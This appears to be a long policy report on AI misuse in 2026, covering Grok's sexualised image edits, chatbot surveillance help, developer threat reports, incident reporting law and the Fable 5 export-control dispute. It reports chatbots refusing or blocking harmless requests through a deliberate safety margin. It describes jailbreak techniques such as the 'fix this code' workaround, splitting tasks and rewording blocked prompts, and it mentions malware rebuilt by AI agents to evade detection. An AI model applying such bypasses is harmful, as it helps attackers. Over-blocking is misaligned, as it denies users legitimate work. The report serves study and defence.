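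The widely quoted figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children is extrapolated from 101 images in CCDH's sample, which staff checked by hand. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives it as a minimum, but it is an estimate. With 101 cases, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition, so the fall from 65 to 3 per cent does not mean that X eliminated nearly all the abuse. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a person reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 58 per cent. In 57 of those, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so the edits may have been consensual. In another 1,436 conversations, the images were no longer available, possibly because X had removed them. Even if all of these had been abusive, the share would have stayed below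 6 per cent, so missing images explain little of the difference.

On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules did not cover Grok's own app or website, where users could keep making images in private and nobody outside the company could count them.

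Abuse continued throughout the period that Fontana and colleagues studied. Users asked for swimwear in only 5 per cent of the abusive conversations, but for some sexualised outfit in 54 per cent and for more revealing clothing in 60 per cent. A rule about bikinis may have moved users to other edits, though nobody has published a comparable breakdown for January. Three quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of change, many of which would look harmless on their own. Some users attached a picture of a costume instead of describing it, so a filter that checked only the text would miss what they wanted.

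A small number of people accounted for much of the abuse. Fontana and colleagues identified 839 users, of whom 170 had made more than one abusive request. These 170 were responsible for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine most active for 20 per cent. Acting against repeat requesters would therefore have been easy and effective, at least until they opened new accounts.

Saying that nobody planned for this use may be too generous to X. Vergnolle argues that safeguards were removed or never built for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, and none assessed Grok. The UK regulator's inquiry was still open in October, when it narrowed to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Reuters had found that Grok still produced sexualised images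 when users said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### Emotional reliance

People who turn to a chatbot in an emotional crisis usually do so in private and ask for nothing forbidden, so the main figures on this use come from developers. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic used Clio to estimate that 2.9 per cent of Claude conversations were emotional, such as counselling or relationship advice. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5 per cent.

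In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates might change.

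The two companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people. Neither figure shows whether the chatbot helped or harmed anyone. Many of the 1.2 million people were presumably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have told it things they had told no one else. To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow similar people over time, some using a chatbot and some not.

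Lawsuits provide a different kind of evidence. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states still have to prove these claims. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

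Unlike Clio, a court case can reveal entire conversations and what happened to the person afterwards. But people go to court over conversations that ended badly, so the cases are little help in estimating how often that happens. They also arrive months or years after a developer could have acted.

### Rebuilding commercial games

Game studios write their programs in source code but sell them as machine code, which people mostly can't read. Decompilation means working backwards from the machine code to readable source code that produces the same program. Hobbyists decompile old games to move them to new machines or to change the gameplay.

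Decompiling a game used to take volunteer teams years. Koebler reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, October 2026) that AI was now doing it easily. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, the task suits AI agents because they can check their own work. An agent writes a piece of code, compares the result with the original game, and tries again until the two match, without a person judging each attempt.

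Not all the hobbyists welcomed this. On 15 October decomp.dev, a site that tracked the progress of such projects, announced it would close. Adam (2026) reports in *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren* that its operator, Luke Street, blamed low-effort AI contributions and people who copied existing projects to make their own versions. Some other communities have given up altogether, according to McClure (2026) in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*.

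This use is still largely benign. It may help to keep old games playable. The main legal question is copyright, which also arises with the AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products that appeared at about the same time. Both attackers and the people who repair software can decompile it to look for flaws. A developer monitoring for harm would probably have seen only programmers getting help with code, which was already among the most common uses of Claude in 2024. The volunteers who lost their community might not have appeared in the data.

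Making games with coding agents and editing pictures with Grok spread in similar ways. Both were easy to try, since a user needed only a sentence, or a coding agent and some patience. The results were also easy to share, and people who saw an edited picture or a working game learned how they could make their own. Emotional reliance is just as easy to start but harder for others to see, which helps to explain why outsiders counted Grok's images within days but still depend on OpenAI for figures on distress.

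In all three cases, a company had made the capability available to a very large number of people at once. If X had first offered photo editing to one user in a hundred, the same rate of use would have produced about 44,000 images in nine days instead of 4.4 million. Those 44,000 would have been plenty to discover what people were doing with it. The number might have been lower still, because fewer users would have seen and copied one another's requests. A small trial can therefore reveal how people use a capability, though it may underestimate how fast that use will grow.

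### Surveillance assembled from ordinary requests

A harmful project can also consist of requests that each look routine. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) put 55 plainly worded requests about surveillance to ChatGPT's public website in spring 2026, without a jailbreak. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33. It answered six of the seven about planning physical surveillance, such as where to place cameras, but only two of the seven about automated systems that monitor people with little human review.

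Some of the requests were openly sinister, including one for hidden microphones in an apartment building. Others could have come from almost any security contractor. A shop might want software that recognises a returning shoplifter's face, and a car park needs to read number plates. Combined with a database of times and places and a list of people who attended a protest, these tools form the main parts of a system for tracking dissidents. Answers sometimes included more than a legitimate customer would need, such as a design for profiling employees that scored how likely each was to file a complaint.

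The 60 per cent success rate does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain wrote and refined the requests to explore what the chatbot could produce, ran each one once, and could not find out which version of the model was answering. The study also did not measure how many people make such requests. OpenAI had already banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests, which is some evidence of real demand.

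Checking each message separately is a weak defence against this sort of project, as it was against the gradual edits on X. Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that consider the whole conversation, including any pictures. A surveillance project may extend over weeks, so a developer would also have to look at the account's history. Even then, a user could ask one company's chatbot about cameras and another's about faces, and neither company would see the whole plan.

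## Reporting misuse so that others can learn from it

When someone splits a harmful project between two companies' chatbots, each company can learn about the other half only if the other company shares what it finds. Companies share some findings privately. Since February 2024, OpenAI has also published threat reports, which describe malicious use that a developer has found and stopped. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish similar reports. Governments have also begun to require reports, but only of the worst incidents.

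### How an investigation becomes a public record

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen safeguards, and share. A case may begin with an automated flag, a concern from the company's enforcement staff, a tip from a partner, or something an investigator notices online.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an operation that the company named "No Bell". After a tip from Meta, investigators found a ChatGPT account, probably Russian, that was writing articles and social media posts about African politics. They searched the internet for the same text and found some of it on Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in countries such as Ghana and Kenya. Facebook's public settings showed that some of the Pages had administrators in Russia and Ukraine, and that one Page, "Kenya Watchtower", had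 previously been called "Farmtown5".

The longer articles had appeared on African news websites, many under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. The investigators found no trace of him in Norway's national research archive or the university's library. A photograph said to show him also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

OpenAI also needed evidence of deception, because praising Russia is not misuse. The fake author was some evidence, and the user's instructions to ChatGPT provided more. The user told ChatGPT that an article arguing that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The user also pasted in a manager's corrections, written in Russian, and sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

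OpenAI banned the account, and Meta banned the Pages. In its report, OpenAI rated the operation's impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (propaganda that stays on one platform) to 6. It placed "No Bell" at the low end of category 4 because news websites had published some of the articles. The operation had little success on social media, where one Page had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. OpenAI did not give the dates of Meta's tip or the ban, so readers cannot tell how long the operation lasted or how quickly OpenAI acted.

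Other cases required more guesswork. OpenAI banned a small group of accounts whose users drafted emails inviting US officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting. The emails resembled ordinary recruitment, but the users claimed to work for a Hong Kong company while writing their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China. OpenAI concluded that they might be trying to recruit sources, but could not tell whether they had sent any emails. The judgement was easier in the case of a worker in a Cambodian fraud operation, who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

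A ban can also come too late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not shut down the system, because it runs on the customer's own computers with other AI models.

### What the four companies publish

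Until early 2026, OpenAI published collections of cases about every four months. It has since reported more often, usually on one or two operations at a time. It followed the February collection with *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June and two disclosures in August. One concerned Cambodian fraud, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, and the other was *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI had made two more disclosures by 8 October.

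Anthropic published fewer but longer reports. Its September report covers nine months and seven kinds of harm, from fraud to weapons development. In June, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking.

| Company | Main reports in 2026 | What they count | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six disclosures between February and early October | Operations, with an impact rating for propaganda | Total bans, and how many cases it investigated |
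| Anthropic | A disclosure on distillation in February, the hacking study in June, a long report in September | Selected cases, 832 hacking accounts, and exchanges used for distillation | Total bans, and ordinary misuse |
| Google | A threat tracker on distillation and hackers' use of AI | Hacking groups and their techniques | How many users misuse Gemini |
| Microsoft | Studies of particular attacks throughout the year | Attacks on its customers and the methods used | How often people misuse its own AI products |

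These differences partly reflect what each company can observe. In July Microsoft described how attackers were stealing data and spreading malicious software through hotel wifi. Two months later Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group using this method had used Claude to build and run much of its operation. Microsoft could study the attack on the victims' side, while Anthropic had the attackers' instructions to Claude. Someone trying to protect a hotel network would need both accounts.

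The most precise figures concern harm to the developers. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in which Alibaba used Claude's answers to improve its own models, a practice called distillation, between May and July 2026. OpenAI linked over 15,000 accounts to a distillation campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Neither company has published a comparable total for fraud. Distillation is easier to count because it produces huge volumes of similar, automated requests, and the companies also have a strong commercial reason to track it.

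### Are attackers still using old methods?

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) states that by October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since its first report in February 2024. A year earlier, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) counted more than 20 operations and networks since the start of 2024. These figures suggest a steady pace of roughly 20 a year while ChatGPT's audience grew enormously. The pace may reflect how many cases investigators can write up more than how many there were. OpenAI's February and June 2026 reports did not update the total.

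Nimmo and colleagues also concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's later reports on propaganda and fraud mostly support this. In one Russian operation, a user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI therefore attributed the difference to audience size and not to the AI-written text.

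The August case was similar. The operation used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a supposed research institute, but filled the institute's website mostly by copying other people's work. In October OpenAI reported a Russian operation in Latin America that used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It was the most influential operation OpenAI had caught, and the first it had placed in category 5 of the Breakout Scale. Its operators had created a front organisation whose employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

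Hacking has changed more. Anthropic found that AI had carried out or coordinated parts of the attack in most of the hacking operations in its September report. The Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software, then rebuild it until it went undetected. Anthropic also described lone criminals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The techniques, such as phishing and stealing passwords, were mostly old, but if one person can now do a team's work, AI is doing more than helping attackers move faster.

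Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, and its broader study is closer to OpenAI's conclusion. Of the 832 accounts, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools, usually malicious software, and only 6.5 per cent had used it to move through a network after breaking in. OpenAI's finding therefore describes most of the known cases, but not those involving the most advanced hackers.

### Why the reports cannot show how common misuse is

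Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Even the 832 accounts were only some of those it had banned for hacking, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify what the users had done. Someone who asked for one piece of malicious code and left was less likely to be included than someone who used Claude for weeks.

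To estimate how common misuse is, a reader would need the number of malicious users and the total number of users, but threat reports give neither. Even a count of every ban would depend on how hard the developer looked. If a developer catches 50 out of 1,000 criminal groups one year and 100 the next, it will report twice as many cases even though the number of groups hasn't changed.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their most striking result. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the study to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain part of this increase, as well as part of the rise in reported AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

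Reports also miss most of what happens after a refusal. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found matching posts online that its models did not appear to have written. If the user had not returned, OpenAI might have recorded a successful refusal and never learned that the campaign had gone ahead.

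The same user's documents described experiments with Chinese open-weight models, whose use OpenAI cannot monitor. In "No Bell", the user had also asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Google's Gemini. A company's report may therefore cover only a small part of an operation, and adding up different companies' cases would count some operations twice.

Estimates of harm are even less reliable than counts of cases, because they often come from the criminals. Messages from one Cambodian fraud network suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. A fraudster may exaggerate to please a manager, and most victims never know that an AI model was involved.

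A company's interests may also influence which cases it reports. The June report described Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices and others that criticised American technology policy, some of them connected to a network spreading false claims about OpenAI. The posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits when readers associate objections to them with foreign propaganda. It did acknowledge that the accounts had exploited existing public concerns.

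Outsiders can check some of what the companies publish. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the supposed institute's website and found that 34 were copies, which anyone could confirm by comparing them with the originals. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that one listed author had not known the institute was using her name. The institute disputes OpenAI's account. The link between the institute and users in Russia depends on account records that only OpenAI holds, and OpenAI could not determine how the institute's representatives in Israel were connected to those users.

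### Why companies hold details back

A full account of how a company caught one attacker would help the next avoid being caught the same way. Anthropic published web addresses used by a network of fake dating apps, but it told only Apple and Google, which could act on the details, how the apps evaded app store reviews. It also published only a small sample of the techniques that rival developers had used to extract Claude's reasoning.

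Privacy is another reason for withholding details. OpenAI blacked out victims' details in the fraudsters' documents, and Guru and colleagues anonymised their data to hide the identities of the people behind the accounts. A company may also keep quiet while police investigate, or to avoid accusing the wrong person.

These reasons do not justify withholding everything. A company could publish how many accounts it banned for fraud in a quarter, or the average time between a flag and a ban, without teaching anyone how to evade detection. Such figures could embarrass the company, though, especially if its rivals did not publish theirs.

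### Incident databases and the press

Public databases collect AI incidents from many companies. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone but relies heavily on news articles as evidence. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by searching the news automatically. AIAAIC summarises harms and controversies that have become public.

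These databases therefore reflect what journalists notice. Grok's edited photographs were on a public social network and led to many articles. A pensioner's loss of their savings to a fraudster using a chatbot may get no coverage, and the databases' editors may miss a harm reported only by a local newspaper in a language they do not read. A rise in the number of entries can mean more harm or just more interest in AI.

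In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) tested how well public records match expert opinion. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a ranking of the main security risks in applications built on language models, and Lambros and Wilson help lead the project. They collected 6,639 incidents, 95 per cent of them from databases of software flaws and the rest from AIAAIC. Three language models sorted the incidents into 20 categories or marked them as outside the list's scope. The researchers corrected the counts for the models' measured errors, then compared the result with a survey of about 29 practitioners.

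The experts' ranking barely agreed with the ranking from the incident data. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.20. Its 90 per cent interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be no better than chance. Prompt injection, in which an attacker uses crafted text to override a model's instructions, ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the incident data. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts but second in the incident data.

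Neither ranking is clearly right. Defences may stop most prompt injections, and companies may keep quiet about those that succeed. Some newer risks have hardly had time to produce incidents. The sorting was also unreliable for some categories. In the worst category, only 13 per cent of the incidents the models put there belonged. Lambros and Wilson found that sorting with other language models did not improve the incident ranking, and no sorting method can recover incidents that nobody reported.

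The category closest to malicious use, "weaponized LLM abuse", contained 863 incidents and ranked eighth in the data, but the experts ranked it seventeenth. Lambros and Wilson suggest this is because it mostly concerns harm done with AI rather than weaknesses in the software. A company that used the list to decide what to monitor could be well protected against attacks on its chatbot but poorly prepared for customers who use it to attack others.

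### What the law requires

Developers choose what to put in a threat report, but three laws set minimum duties to report serious incidents to governments.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the EU's voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duty in force since August 2025; the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 |
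| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk and deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents at the largest frontier developers | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

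The thresholds differ widely. In the EU, one death can be enough if the model directly or indirectly led to it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Hardly any of the cases in the 2026 threat reports would qualify. "No Bell" would not, and the Cambodian fraud network almost certainly would not, even if it was defrauding hundreds of people a month.

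The laws also do little to inform the public directly. Developers in California report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. It must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, which could bring in cases that a developer has missed or does not want to disclose.

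Developers must report disasters and choose to publish striking cases, but most fraud, harassment and small-scale hacking falls into neither category. A law could require developers to report regular totals of such misuse instead of individual cases, much as the EU requires large social networks to publish figures on the content they remove.

### Researchers who test models without permission

Outside researchers could fill some of the gaps, but testing a model's safeguards often means breaking its terms of use. A developer that detects a jailbreak may close the account without asking why the person tried it. Losing access can end a research project, and researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company.

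Researchers in the United States also face some legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the technical locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. How either law applies to jailbreaking a chatbot is unsettled. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy may not cover someone testing for racial bias or emotional harm, which are not security flaws in the usual sense. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for research into such problems in AI.

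Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, they would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Independent reviewers, such as universities, could approve researchers in advance, so that a company could not simply exclude its critics.

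The main objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers, and a promise never to suspend an account would be dangerous if the user was building a weapon. Advance approval answers much of this, because a criminal is unlikely to submit a research plan to a university. It works less well for independent hobbyists, who have found many jailbreaks and have no institution to vouch for them. A developer could still protect them by restoring the account of anyone who had reported the problem privately, harmed nobody and kept no one else's data.

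Bug bounties and trusted access programs give some people permission to test models, but the developer decides who takes part and which subjects they may test. A bounty for biological jailbreaks does not protect someone studying how a chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers. Researchers also need someone to respond to their findings. When Shen and colleagues submitted their paper, most of the companies they had alerted had not responded. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues called for standard report forms and a shared centre that would report each flaw to every developer it might affect.

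### What a useful report would contain

A threat report would be more useful to other developers, researchers and the public if it included:

- how the company learned of the case, and the dates of the first known activity, the detection and the ban;
- the evidence linking the accounts to one another and to a person or group, with a confidence level for each link;
- what the model refused and what it helped with, as when Anthropic reported that Claude had refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user but did worse when the user split up the work;
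- which parts of the operation used AI, and whether the user had other tools that could have done the same job;
- the effects that investigators confirmed, listed separately from the attackers' own boasts;
- which safeguard failed and what the company changed afterwards;
- technical details that others can search for, such as web addresses and file names;
- how the company chose its cases, and how many similar ones it left out;
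- total accounts flagged, investigated, banned and restored on appeal, counted the same way every time;
- what the company withheld, why, and which authorities or other companies received it;
- a way for people named in the report, and for outside researchers, to challenge mistakes.

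## Judging how serious a jailbreak is and what to do about it

When someone reports a way past a model's safeguards, the developer has to decide how dangerous it is and how drastically to respond. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about both, and Claude Fable 5 was offline for 19 days.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had no obvious reason to want the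 model withdrawn.

Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave it 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic for not taking the government's concerns seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything.

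The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost Fable at about 10 p.m.

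Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, which makes sense if officials cared more about who was using a model than about what it would refuse. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

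### What the Amazon researchers did

Amazon did not publish its report or confirm that it had tested the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had sent her the report and asked for her opinion.

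In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". In several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts for testing whether the repairs worked.

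In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known flaws. It later added that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may be what Moussouris describes as test scripts. A script often has to try the attack to check that a repair works, so a defender may call it a test while an official calls it an exploit.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. If these results hold, the technique gave an attacker nothing they could not get from another chatbot. The comparison would be more convincing if Anthropic had published its prompts and the number of attempts each model needed, because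 a flaw is easier to spot when the tester already knows that the file contains one.

Officials described a far more dangerous jailbreak to Fox Business. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

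Most of the public technical evidence therefore comes from the company that stood to lose from the order. Anthropic ran the comparison, chose Moussouris as a reviewer and reported the favourable opinion of the government's testers. Moussouris risked her own reputation on her assessment. Other security professionals joined her in signing an open letter that asked Lutnick to lift the controls, but the other signatories had not seen the report. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a later, independent test by FAR.AI that found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But FAR.AI ran the test after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, and did not examine whether Amazon's technique had been dangerous in June.

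### What the government wanted

Lutnick's order cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman connected this to wider US worries about China and Russia. Some reports linked the order to a group with ties to China, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions that the link rests on anonymous sources. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

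Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler, when pressed about that evaluation, pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had praised both the original and the improved safeguards. Both accounts could be true if officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was the case without seeing the government's evaluation.

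Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes Lutnick's three conditions for lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases, including for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

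None of these conditions specifies how resistant to jailbreaks a model must be, so a developer could not tell from them whether another jailbreak like "fix this code" would lead to a bug report or another shutdown.

### The safety margin

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as getting past a safeguard. As a precaution, Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the suspension, Anthropic published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers use.

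| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
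| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, though the margin causes some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets the model to do things within the safety margin. It classed the Amazon technique as minor. A wide margin makes people more likely to find minor jailbreaks, because there are more harmless things to unblock. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, so it is still less serious than a universal one.

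The exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's list classes writing exploits as high-risk regardless of what other models can do. Anthropic published the list after the dispute, when it knew which classifications would help its case. But Haiku 4.5 can reproduce the demonstration, so the demonstration is weak evidence that anyone had reached the abilities that set Mythos apart.

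Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders, because the prompts worked by asking for defensive help. She was right about the drawback, since Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

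Suppose programmers send ten million coding requests a day, of which 1,000 use the Amazon technique. The classifier would stop about 990 of them. If it also wrongly blocked one in 1,000 of the others, it would interrupt about 10,000 harmless requests, or about ten for each request that used the technique. Many of the 990 would also come from people repairing their own software.

The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in the report. In the 2023 tests by Shen and colleagues, many blocked prompts worked again after rewording, so a developer should also test new versions of the technique written by people who know how the fix works. In any case, Fable 5.1's looser rules soon allowed most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a workaround to do.

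### A scale for grading jailbreaks

Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale so that developers and governments could describe a jailbreak in the same terms. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
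- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0.

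Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different skills. A jailbreak that takes a prompting expert weeks to reproduce but lets an experienced hacker do something new would score high for gain and low for ease. Unreliable output lowers the gain. If a model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to identify those three.

Assessors add up the scores and convert the total to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 is always rated CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. For other jailbreaks, assessors can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another.

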